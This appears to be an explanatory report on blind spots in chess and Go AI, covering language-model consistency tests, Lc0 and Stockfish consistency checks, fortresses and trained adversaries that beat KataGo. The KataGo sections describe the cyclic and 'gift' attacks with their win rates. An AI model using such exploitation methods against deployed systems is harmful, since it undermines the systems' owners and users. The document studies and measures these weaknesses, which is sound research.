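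The variants separate knowledge of the rules from good judgement, which random boards tend to mix. This network's knowledge of the rules carried over to new settings almost completely, but its judgement did so only in part. It gained its strength from positions in human games, although the moves it copied came from an engine.

### How people cope with random boards

People also depend on familiar positions. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed a master, a strong club player and a beginner positions for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the board from memory. With middlegame positions from real games, the master placed about 16 of the 24 to 26 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner did on real positions.

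The master didn't need to have seen a position before to recall it well. In a further test with puzzles from master games, he recognised four of the nine positions and recalled 83% of their pieces correctly, compared with 79% for the other five. Chase and Simon concluded that strong players remember familiar groups of pieces, which random placement breaks up. Their experiment used only three players and a few random boards, so it could easily have missed a small effect, and later research did find a slight advantage for stronger players on random positions.

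Chase and Simon tested memory rather than the choice of moves, but their results suggest that people, too, would choose worse moves on random boards, or at least need more time. The results don't suggest that people would break the rules, because a player looking at a board doesn't have to remember it.

Pleiss and colleagues did not test human players on their positions. They rely on a 2023 experiment in which experts and novices looked for checks on a simplified display, with the pieces shown either as the usual symbols or as unfamiliar letters. The letters slowed people down, but both groups made errors less than 1% of the time with either symbols or letters. This supports the view that people keep to the rules in unfamiliar conditions, but only the notation was unfamiliar, not the arrangement of the pieces. Nobody asked the participants to find a move on a crowded random board, where a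 novice might well overlook a distant bishop giving check.

Human players would probably still do much better than language models. GPT-5 at moderate effort played an illegal move in a fifth of such positions. A careful club player with no clock would check whether the king was under attack, and would be very unlikely to make illegal moves that often. The gap would be smaller if the player were under time pressure or had only a FEN to read.

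### Models of late 2026

No one appears to have published a repeat of the random-placement experiment with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Two recent projects are closely related but do not answer the question.

*Game Arena* (2026) describes a mode that Google DeepMind and Kaggle have added to their platform, in which games start from set openings to make models play a wider range of positions than they would choose themselves. But the openings are the 20 most popular two-move openings on Lichess, so they are among the most familiar positions in chess.

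*RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on much stranger positions, though the model didn't have to choose a move in them. The positions come from composed problems in retrograde analysis, where the solver works out how a position could have arisen. Depending on the problem, the solver must find either a complete game of an exact length that ends in the given position or the moves that must have come last. An ordinary engine can't solve these problems because it only searches forward.

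GPT-6 Astra at high effort gave the right final answer in 2 of 24 attempts without tools and in 6 of 24 when it could run code. These figures understate its ability because Pricope chose ten of the twelve problems partly because the model had failed on them or on related ones. It solved 11 of the 58 problems in the larger pool on both of its two attempts without tools. There are no results from human solvers, and problems like these are hard for strong players too.

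The published failures differ from GPT-5's illegal moves. In one problem, GPT-6 Astra had to construct a very unusual game of 45 half-moves. Both of its attempts with code reached the right position through legal moves, but took 47 half-moves. In one attempt, it then concluded that 45 was impossible because a pawn blocked the bishop's path. In the actual solution, the bishop passes before the pawn gets there.

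In another answer, GPT-6 Astra wrongly ruled out a king move because the king's starting square was under attack. A king may be in check at the start of a turn, and this one escaped by capturing a bishop. GPT-5 often failed to notice a check on a random board, whereas GPT-6 Astra noticed the attack here but applied the rule to the king's square before the move instead of after it.

Pricope suspects that such errors occur because few worked explanations of retrograde problems exist online, but didn't test this. The results are weak evidence of how well GPT-6 Astra would choose moves on random boards. In the benchmark of false statements described earlier, which is better evidence, GPT-5.5 with reasoning was almost always right about boards scrambled by random moves. Current reasoning models therefore probably play fewer illegal moves on strange boards than GPT-5 did in 2025, but it is unknown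 whether their legal moves have improved as much.

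## What do engines trained by self-play get wrong?

Researchers have found positions in both chess and Go that an amateur can judge correctly and a superhuman engine can't. These positions are better evidence of a blind spot than Lc0's weaker play on boards with randomly placed pieces. Those boards are hard as well as unfamiliar, so almost any player would play worse on them.

### Why a strong engine can have gaps

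Self-play corrects a mistake only if the opponent punishes it in some game. Suppose the network wrongly judges a formation to be safe. The same network plays both sides, so the opponent misjudges the formation too and doesn't attack. The side with the formation then does as well as the network predicted, and training on the result reinforces the mistake.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. They also expect real self-play to have found most of the weaknesses that are easy to exploit. But a real program plays a limited number of games with limited search, so the proof doesn't apply to it, and weaknesses that are hard to find can survive.

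The search rule explains how a good move can go unnoticed. As Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, describe it, AlphaZero's search extends each line with the move *a* that has the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *C* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

Here *Q* is the average result of the lines already tried after the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, or 0 if the move is untried. *P* is the probability the network gives the move, *N* and *n* are the numbers of visits to the position and to the move, and *C* is a factor that grows slowly during the search.

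Suppose the favourite move averages +0.30, while the network gives a probability of 0.1% to another move that wins. If *C* is 1.25, the untried move scores 0.00125 × √*N*. After 800 visits, the number AlphaZero used per move in training, its score is only 0.035. The search would first try the move after about 58,000 visits, or somewhat earlier because *C* grows. Even then, one visit helps only if the network rates the resulting position as good.

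AlphaZero's random noise makes the search more likely to try such moves from the position on the board, but not from positions deeper in the search. Zahavy and colleagues' version also picks moves partly at random for the first 30 moves of each training game. Even so, a formation that takes many cooperative moves to build will be rare in training games.

Search can make up for a bad evaluation if the consequences appear in the lines it examines. If they lie beyond those lines, the engine depends on the network to detect the danger.

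### Four consistency checks on Lc0

Humans can't reliably judge the evaluations of an engine that is stronger than all of them, so Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr checked whether Lc0's evaluations of related positions were consistent with each other. The relation between the positions determines how their correct evaluations must be related. If Lc0's evaluations aren't related in that way, at least one of them is wrong, although we can't tell from the check which.

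Fluri and colleagues used four checks:

- **Forced moves:** if a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
- **Recommended moves:** the evaluation should stay about the same after the engine's own preferred move.
- **Mirrored positions:** if White and Black swap places, the player to move should have the same chances.
- **Board symmetries:** without pawns or castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.

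For example, the position from the first section, with Black to move, has this mirrored version with White to move:

`rnbq1rk1/pppp1ppp/5n2/4p3/1b2P3/2NP4/PPP2PPP/R1BQKBNR w KQ - 1 4`

White's chances here must equal Black's chances in the original.

The first three checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so to test the symmetries the researchers generated 200,000 random ones where both sides had the same four pieces. Lc0 searched 400 nodes (positions in its search tree) for each evaluation, which the researchers consider enough for superhuman play.

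Lc0's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 is worth a quarter of a point in the expected result. The table gives the share of positions in which the evaluations differed by more than each amount:

| Check | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetries | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
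| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Mirrored positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large differences are rare, but the researchers tested so many positions that they still found about 180 differences over 0.5 for the symmetries and 120 for the recommended moves. The symmetry figures are high partly because the researchers took the largest difference across seven transformed boards, whereas the other checks compare only two positions. Small differences after a recommended move are normal, since the game is then one move closer to its result.

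Lc0's near-perfect record on mirrored positions is probably weak evidence of how well it understands chess. Its network receives the board from the perspective of the player to move, so both versions of a position produce almost the same input.

Lc0 failed the recommended-move check on the rook move from the first section, which took its estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to 0%. The search after the move started one half-move later, which apparently allowed it to reach White's forced checkmate. In other examples, rotating or mirroring the board changed the player's estimated winning chances by up to 69 percentage points.

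### How much more search helps

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search:

| Nodes | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 0.06% | under 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

Search corrects most of the network's large errors. Differences over 0.5 are about a hundred times rarer at 400 nodes than with the network alone. After that, progress is slower. Searching eight times as many nodes, 3,200 instead of 400, cut the number of differences over 0.05 to a third. If that trend continued, cutting the number to a tenth would take about 80 times as much search as the original 400 nodes.

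These rates also depend on how the researchers chose the positions. They tried a genetic algorithm that started from random pawnless positions, kept those with the largest differences, and combined and altered them. With Lc0 searching 1,600 nodes, 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions it examined had differences over 0.5, compared with 0.05% of random ones. So an opponent who looks for an engine's errors will find more of them than the averages suggest.

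### The same checks on Stockfish

Stockfish did not learn mainly by self-play, so its results help show whether these failures are specific to self-play engines. Fluri and colleagues tested Stockfish 15.1 with its neural network and with its older evaluation function, which humans wrote by hand. They gave each version enough search to match Lc0 at 400 nodes in actual games. They also ran the handwritten version with less search. These are the shares of positions with differences over 0.5:

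| Evaluation | Nodes | Recommended | Mirrored | Forced | Symmetries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 81,000 | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Handwritten | 4.1 million | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Handwritten | 81,000 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

These rates are higher than Lc0's, but the two engines aren't directly comparable because Stockfish reports a certain win once a win is likely enough, which exaggerates the differences between its evaluations. Comparing Stockfish's handwritten and neural versions is fairer. With equal search, the handwritten version was about as inconsistent as the neural one, or more so. With 50 times as much search, it was more consistent. So an engine that never learned from its own games also fails these checks, and the amount of search seems to matter more than where the evaluation came from.

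Méndez and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, used similar checks on more than 40,000 positions and found deviations in Stockfish 15 on every check. One check replaced a piece with a better one, such as a rook with a queen, which shouldn't make the position worse for that player. But they limited Stockfish to searching ten half-moves ahead, and their positions included random ones and composed checkmate problems.

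Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reproduced these results under the original conditions. They then tried positions from real games, deeper searches and other versions of Stockfish, and found the engine's evaluations much more consistent. For each position they studied, the differences disappeared beyond a certain search depth.

Martin and colleagues traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. Stockfish cuts short or skips lines that look unpromising, and its choice of which to cut depends on what it has already examined. Turning the board changes the order, so two equivalent positions can lead to different searches. They regard this as a normal feature of the search, not a bug.

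An engine may need to search more than 20 half-moves ahead to evaluate a position consistently. Searching to that depth in a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish 15 gave White a slight advantage of 0.66 pawns. In the mirrored position, it gave Black a decisive advantage of 2.17 pawns, when the answer should have been 0.66 again.

Consistency checks can't show that deeper search has removed every error, because an engine may give the same wrong evaluation to both positions. The failures over 0.5 don't establish a blind spot either, because they are scattered among hundreds of thousands of positions and the published rates don't group them into a recognisable class. The results do suggest that many inconsistencies come from limited search and would occur however the engine had learned. Hu and colleagues describe similar tests for language models.

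### Fortresses and Penrose's puzzle

In a fortress, one side is far behind in material but the other has no way to make progress. Such positions are difficult for engines because nothing happens within the search horizon to correct a bad evaluation. The best-known example is a puzzle associated with the mathematician Roger Penrose, with White to move:

`8/p7/kpP5/qrp1b3/rpP2b2/pP4b1/P3K3/8 w - - 0 1`

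Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, while White has only four pawns besides the king. But Black's queen, rooks and king are stuck behind their own pawns. Only the bishops can move, and all three are on dark squares, so they can't attack White's pawns, which are on light squares. White can draw by moving the king only between light squares, where no bishop can attack it. Capturing a rook would be a mistake, because it would free Black's other pieces.

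A person can work this out without calculating long variations. Zahavy and colleagues report that AlphaZero's network evaluated the position as a win and that its search changed the evaluation to a loss, but both evaluations were wrong.

They tested AlphaZero on 53 fortresses and similar positions, the "Penrose set", and on a small "Challenge set" of puzzles in which the solver must find several moves. AlphaZero searched a million simulated lines per position, but did badly on both sets. The researchers then let new versions begin some of their self-play games from the puzzle positions, without telling them the solutions:

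| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.8% | 3.6% |
| Self-play also from the puzzles | 76.5% | 96.2% |
| The same, with extra exploration | 94.1% | 100% |
| Self-play from part of the Penrose set, tested on the rest | not tested | 88.2% |
| Self-play from one Penrose position, tested on another | not tested | 11.8% |

The same learning method could solve nearly all the puzzles after practising on them, so the failures came largely from lack of experience. The extra exploration included starting games from later stages of the Challenge puzzles and choosing moves more randomly. Judging by the last two rows, practising on varied fortresses helps with similar ones, but practising on a single fortress barely helps with a different one.

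These figures come from quickly trained versions that were weaker than the researchers' full AlphaZero. The puzzles are also a biased sample, since people collected or composed them to defeat computers. Still, Zahavy and colleagues say humans can solve most of them. If so, fortresses fit the definition of a blind spot, because engines fail on a recognisable class of positions that much weaker players can handle.

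Lc0 also has trouble with fortresses. Zahavy and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson collected fortresses and varied them by adding or removing pieces. Even after a million simulated lines, the best Lc0 network he tested did not solve them all. In some positions it had not explored the right move enough. In others it chose the right move but misjudged the position. Considering several of Lc0's preferred moves, instead of only the top one, improved the results.

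Other engines also handle fortresses poorly. Crystal, a modified version of Stockfish, includes special code to detect them, which would be unnecessary if ordinary search dealt with them well. Self-play explains why AlphaZero's training included so few of these positions, but the search horizon is a problem for any engine.

### A team of different AlphaZeros

Zahavy and colleagues also tried to reduce such gaps without adding the puzzles to training. They trained ten players in a single network, using an input label to identify each player. One player earned rewards only for winning. The others also earned rewards for reaching positions where their pieces stood on different squares from those of the most similar teammate. Together, the ten players played as many training games as one AlphaZero.

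The players chose different openings and pawn structures. The team scored 57% against AlphaZero, an advantage of about 50 Elo points, when a rule picked the best player for each opening based on results in other games. This suggests that some of AlphaZero's weaknesses came from settling on one way to play.

The benefit for the hardest puzzles was smaller. In the largest experiment, each player searched 100 million lines per position, and a rule chose one player's answer without knowing the solution. This solved 9.2 percentage points more of the Hard Talkchess collection than using only the player trained purely to win. It made no difference on the Challenge set and slightly lowered the score on the Penrose set, though that drop was within the margin of error.

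Counting a puzzle as solved if any player on the team solved it raised the score on Hard Talkchess by a further 15.8 points. The difficulty was knowing which player to trust, because a player that misjudges a fortress can be as confident as one that judges it correctly.

### Beating KataGo

The most serious known blind spot of a self-play engine is in KataGo, a Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent, which they call an adversary, to beat KataGo.

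The adversary learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. While searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could submit any position to that network but had no access to the network's parameters. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but failed in all 1,000 games once the researchers restricted when KataGo could pass.

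They then trained a second adversary against the protected version. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually puts its winning chances above 99% for most of the game and often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. This "cyclic attack" also works against KataGo without the passing restriction:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
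|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

More search helps, but too little to be a practical defence. KataGo still lost most games with ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on expensive home hardware. The size of the improvement between the last two rows is uncertain because each covers only 50 games.

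Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but human amateurs still beat it easily. It therefore defeats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, not by playing better overall.

People can exploit this weakness too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving it nine stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs, but without further training the computer adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

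### Three attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the cyclic attack already under way. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000. It still won by capturing a ring.

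Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, a transformer replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. For each defence, they trained attackers against the defended program:

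| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | adapted cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
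| Transformer | adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits, so all these versions were too. The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more, but none stopped the attacks entirely. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much computing power as the program it beat. The attacker's collapse at 4,096 visits suggests that repeated training can narrow the weakness.

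The gift attack exploited a different weakness in KataGo than the cyclic attack did. KataGo unnecessarily gave away two stones and then needed to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade the recapture. This is odd because KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network's input marks the moves the rule forbids.

As in the fortress experiment, training on known examples fixed those examples but did not reliably fix related ones. The new rings differed from the known ones in size, shape or the stones inside them. A human can learn to defend against the whole class from a simple explanation, but KataGo's network apparently learned narrower patterns.

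The transformer learned from its own self-play games and had the same weakness. This makes it less likely that the weakness arises because convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings, as KataGo's developer had suggested. Playing at 512 visits, the transformer lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself may settle on a way of judging groups that neither side challenges. The experiment doesn't establish this, because both kinds of network learned by self-play. A Go program of similar strength that learned another way would be a better test.

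Engines can instead train against a varied pool of opponents, in the hope that one of them will find the weakness. In chess, Zahavy and colleagues found that engines solved no more puzzles when their opponents were chosen by more elaborate methods than by simpler ones. They suggest that such methods help little in chess because a stronger player usually beats a weaker one regardless of style. In Go, KataGo beats professionals but loses to an adversary that amateurs can beat, although strong Go players were also supposed to follow this pattern.

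Wang and colleagues left attacks in other games to future work, so their results don't show whether Lc0 has a comparable weakness. Humans have beaten chess engines by exploiting their habits. In 2008, for example, Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the leading engine, by closing the position and letting it overreach. Rybka did not learn by self-play, but it would be sensible to try blocked positions first when attacking Lc0, because it has trouble with fortresses.

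## Do language models and engines fail the same consistency checks?

Hu and colleagues asked each of six general language models to evaluate a chess position and then a rewritten version of it. The same kind of test had exposed contradictions in Lc0 and Stockfish. The models contradicted themselves far more often than the engines had, although the two studies used different units, positions and amounts of calculation. Hu and colleagues first posted their results in December 2025 and have since revised them.

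### The checks

The models were the November 2025 versions of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Chat, Kimi K2 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Only Gemini reasoned before answering. Each model had to return a centipawn score and a winning probability, both from White's point of view, but could decline to evaluate a position it considered illegal or was unsure about.

There were seven sets of 500 items. Four of them consist of pairs with a known relation:

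- Rotation turns the board by 180 degrees. It works only without pawns, which move in one direction, and the evaluation should stay the same.
- Mirroring swaps left and right, and again the evaluation should stay the same.
- A colour swap exchanges the two sides, including whose turn it is, so White's score should change its sign.
- A change of format replaces the FEN with an English list of the pieces and their squares, which contains the same information.

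For example, a white king on e1 moves to d8 under rotation and to d1 under mirroring. It becomes a black king on e8 under a colour swap.

A model that answered "0" to everything would pass all four of these checks. A fifth set therefore uses pairs of positions one move apart, with nearly identical FENs but evaluations that differ by at least 80 centipawns. The last two sets contain illegal positions and positions with only one legal move.

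The positions for the rotation, mirroring and colour-swap sets came from random legal moves, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. For rotation, the researchers then removed all the pawns.

### One pair in detail

This is a position from the colour-swap set, with Black to move, followed by its swapped version, with White to move:

`4q2r/2pbnpnp/pr2k3/1pP4N/N3p1Pp/P1P1P2B/R4R2/2BK4 b - - 1 32`

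`2bk4/r4r2/p1p1p2b/n3P1pP/1Pp4n/PR2K3/2PBNPNP/4Q2R w - - 1 32`

In the first position, Black has a queen and White doesn't. Stockfish scores it at −447, a large advantage for Black. In the second, White has the queen, and Stockfish scores it at +425. The two scores should sum to zero, but they sum to −22.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored both positions at −450 and gave White a 15% chance of winning in each. The first score is nearly the same as Stockfish's, but the second gives the advantage to the wrong side, so the two are inconsistent by 900 centipawns. Kimi K2 Turbo made the same mistake, scoring both at −280. DeepSeek Chat's scores of −150 and +150 are consistent but much too close to zero.

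Engines often report scores from the point of view of the player to move, and a model that had learned to do this might confuse the two conventions. That confusion can't explain Claude's answers, because both scores would have been positive under the player-to-move convention.

### Results

Hu and colleagues count a pair as consistent if the two scores match to within 300 centipawns, about the value of a knight or bishop. Scores above 10,000, which stand for a forced checkmate, and missing answers count against the model. These are the shares of all 500 pairs that were consistent, and the share of illegal positions that each model rejected:

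| Model | Rotation | Mirroring | Colour swap | FEN and English | Illegal positions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8% | 73.2% | 71.0% | 97.4% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2% | 65.2% | 75.4% | 94.4% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.6% | 76.0% | 77.4% | 93.0% | 44.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 9.0% | 71.0% | 50.0% | 88.2% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6% | 27.2% | 32.2% | 59.8% | 96.0% |
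| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.6% | 42.8% | 34.0% | 54.2% | 55.6% |

Some of the failures are technical. Kimi lost 455 of its 6,000 answers because its provider limited the number of requests, and Gemini ran out of tokens 144 times.

The high agreement between FEN and English is less impressive than it looks, because the positions come from the first 8 to 20 half-moves of real games. Neither side is usually far ahead at that stage, so even rough evaluations will often be within 300 centipawns of each other.

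Kimi scored mirrored positions much more consistently than colour-swapped ones. When it gave ordinary scores to both positions in a pair, the scores differed by more than 300 centipawns in 9% of mirrored pairs and 41% of colour-swapped pairs. Only colour swaps require a change of sign, so Kimi's main difficulty may have been working out which side had the advantage.

Each model answered each question only once, so some of the contradictions could be random variation between answers. That is unlikely to be the main cause for GPT-5.1, because its scores for FEN and English differed by more than 300 centipawns in only 4 pairs, compared with 127 for colour swaps. However, random variation may be smaller in quiet opening positions.

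### Kings that aren't there

All six models failed the rotation check, but in different ways. GPT-5.1 usually returned an ordinary score for each position, but of the 366 pairs where it did so, 352 broke the 300-centipawn limit. Claude and DeepSeek often reported a forced checkmate where Stockfish, searching ten half-moves ahead, found none. Grok often gave no evaluation.

The refusals are the clearest evidence of what went wrong. Every rotated position was legal and had exactly one king of each colour, yet the models together declined to evaluate one 1,367 times. In 1,324 of these cases they described the position as illegal or impossible, and in 818 they stated that one side had more than one king. Claude, for instance, rejected a position, saying that White had kings on d1 and e1.

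Hu and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to read FENs in their usual form, which begins with Black's home rows and ends with White's. Rotation puts White's pieces where Black's normally are. In 444 of the 500 rotated positions, the white king stood on one of Black's two home rows.

The positions were unusual even before rotation, since few real games reach a crowded board without pawns. But the models refused only 355 of the originals, about a quarter as many as the rotated versions, so the unusual material explains only part of the problem. A smaller complication is that in 223 pairs the original position allowed castling and the rotated one did not, so their values are only approximately equal.

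Lc0 and the language models fail the same kind of consistency check, but the causes seem to differ. The language models often misread the position before they evaluate it. Lc0 receives the position directly from a program, so it can't mistakenly add an extra king, and most of its large errors disappear when it searches further.

### Averages that hide the failures

According to the revised paper, the models should not be compared by their average gap on rotated pairs. GPT-5.1 has by far the largest average gap, 2,531 centipawns, compared with 627 for Claude. But the averages include only pairs with two ordinary scores: 366 pairs for GPT-5.1 and 48 for Claude. Most of Claude's failures were refusals or checkmate scores, which are excluded.

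A Lichess blog post about the first version, *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?*, concluded that ChatGPT made the most errors overall, many of them because of rotation. The revised figures don't support that ranking. With rotation excluded, GPT-5.1 had the smallest average gap of the six models.

### Rejecting illegal positions

The illegal positions had faults such as two white kings, no black king or a white pawn on the first row. The models rejected between 44.2% and 96.0% of them.

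A high rejection rate is useful only if the model also accepts legal positions. Gemini rejected 96.0% of the illegal positions, but it also declined to evaluate at least 14% of the legal ones in the four paired sets above. GPT-5.1 rejected 90.0% of the illegal positions and only 4.7% of the legal ones. Grok was the worst at distinguishing the two, rejecting 55.6% of the illegal positions and 24.4% of the legal ones.

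Engines don't necessarily do better on this check. In one example with an illegal white pawn on g1, Gemini correctly rejected the position, but DeepSeek evaluated it as a certain win for White, GPT-5.1 gave +250 and Stockfish gave +511. An engine relies on other software to supply a legal position, so its failure to reject an illegal one is weak evidence about how well it plays.

### How far the engine results are comparable

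Fluri and colleagues measured the size of Lc0's contradictions in terms of the expected game result, on a scale from −1 to +1. Hu and colleagues used centipawns, which exaggerate differences in positions that are already decided.

Claude's answers to the worked pair allow a conversion, because they include a winning probability:

1. A 15% chance for White corresponds to an expected result of 2 × 0.15 − 1 = −0.70.
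2. After the colour swap, White's expected result should be +0.70.
3. Claude again gave −0.70, so the gap is 1.40 out of a possible 2.

Fluri and colleagues tested Lc0 on 400,000 pairs of mirrored positions, which Hu and colleagues call colour swaps, and found no gap above 0.75. Stockfish with its neural network had gaps above 1.0 in about 0.01% of pairs, or roughly 40, though its scores exaggerate such gaps. Claude's error would therefore be extreme for either engine. The conversion treats 15% as the expected score, with draws counting half. If the 15% excludes draws, the gap is smaller, but it still exceeds 0.75 unless the probability of a draw is about a third or more.

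The conversion rate from one pair can't be applied to the others. If winning chances follow the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, fitted to Claude's answer of 15% at −450, a 300-centipawn gap between −150 and +150 equals 0.56 in expected result, but the same gap between +1200 and +1500 equals only about 0.01. Some differences that exceed the 300-centipawn limit would therefore hardly matter on the engine scale. The models gave winning probabilities with all their scores, and their raw answers are public, so anyone could repeat the analysis in the engine study's units.

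Units alone probably don't explain the difference in error rates. When Claude gave ordinary scores to both positions in a colour-swapped pair, the scores were inconsistent 18% of the time. Stockfish's neural version had a gap of more than 0.5 in 0.9% of such pairs. For units to account for the whole difference, about 95% of Claude's inconsistencies would have to be in positions where the result was hardly in doubt.

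The choice of positions also favours the engine. Hu and colleagues kept a rotated or mirrored pair only if Stockfish's two scores were within 80 centipawns of each other, and a colour-swapped pair only if they were within 60. They filtered the pairs this way because they needed a trustworthy reference, but it meant Stockfish could not fail on them. The filter may have helped the language models too, if the pairs that confuse an engine also tend to confuse them.

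The biggest difference may be how much calculation each system could do before answering. Lc0 examined 400 positions before each evaluation, while five of the six language models had to answer immediately. Lc0's network without search, which gives contradictory evaluations much more often, would be a fairer comparison, but nobody has published rotation results for it.

Gemini used reasoning but still did worse than most of the other models on three of the four paired checks. Because the models differ in other ways, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. In most tests that compared the same model with and without reasoning, reasoning greatly reduced errors. It is unknown how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do on these checks at high effort.

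### Which errors researchers have measured

The table summarizes the evidence on six kinds of error. "Inferred" means the entry is based on a related test or on how the player works, and "untested" means there appears to be no published test.

| Kind of error | General language models | Chess-only networks trained by imitation | Self-play engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves | Measured: 0% to 2% of first attempts by most leading reasoning models | Measured: under 0.3% of moves in ordinary games, given enough training data | Measured: none, because program code removes them |
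| Contradictions under symmetry | Measured: at least 89% of rotated pairs, mostly without reasoning | Untested | Measured: gaps above 0.5 in 0.09% of pawnless positions (Lc0) |
| Random positions | Measured: 299 centipawns lost per move (GPT-5, moderate effort) | Inferred: mostly legal but weaker moves, from boards with unusual sets of pieces | Measured: 54 centipawns lost per move (Lc0) |
| Long calculation | Inferred: weak, from composed problems | Inferred: weak, because they don't search | Measured: 11.8% of a small set of hard puzzles solved (AlphaZero) |
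| Fortresses | Untested | Untested | Measured: 3.6% of the Penrose set solved (AlphaZero) |
| Opponents that adapt | Untested | Measured: illegal moves forced in 35% to 100% of games | Measured in Go, where KataGo lost to much weaker players; inferred for chess |

Random positions are the only case in which the same researchers gave the same boards to general language models and a self-play engine. The figures in the other rows come from different tests, so readers can't use them to judge which kind of player is worse.

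A few dozen questions would be enough to fill the gap for fortresses. The test would need new fortresses, because people have written so much about Penrose's puzzle that a language model might know the answer without being able to work it out.

### How weakness hides a blind spot

Blind spots are harder to detect in a player that often makes mistakes. Suppose a strong engine errs in 2% of ordinary positions and 20% of fortresses. It fails ten times as often in fortresses, which is easy to notice. If a weak player errs in 50% of ordinary positions, its error rate can only double, even if it gets every fortress wrong.

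On Tang's checkmate puzzles, Stockfish found the right move in essentially every position, even when limited to a twentieth of a second. RedPajama 3B, a small general language model, found it about 1% of the time, and only 19% of its answers were legal moves. It solved so few puzzles that its results barely show which ones are especially hard for it.

More search makes Lc0 both stronger and more consistent. Among the six language models, those whose evaluations were closest to Stockfish's also tended to have the fewest contradictions, except when the board was rotated. A higher rate of contradictions may therefore reflect general weakness rather than a specific blind spot. Rotation is the most likely blind spot in these models, because even those that did well on the other checks failed the rotation check almost completely.

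### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would compare players of equal strength and ask whether they fail on the same positions. It could work like this:

1. Choose a language model and a self-play network that score equally well against the same opponents in ordinary games. Matching them on strange positions instead would remove the difference that the test is looking for.
2. Give both the same positions, with the board in view and a list of legal moves. Include ordinary positions as well as suspected blind spots such as fortresses.
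3. Count a move as an error if it reduces the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) uses this definition of a blunder for human games, and it avoids the problem with centipawns in decided positions.
4. Measure how far the two sets of errors overlap beyond what chance would produce.

The last step needs a correction because two good players agree most of the time anyway. If each gets 95% of positions right and their errors are unrelated, they will still both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of positions. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of image-recognition models, uses a standard formula to remove this effect:

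κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

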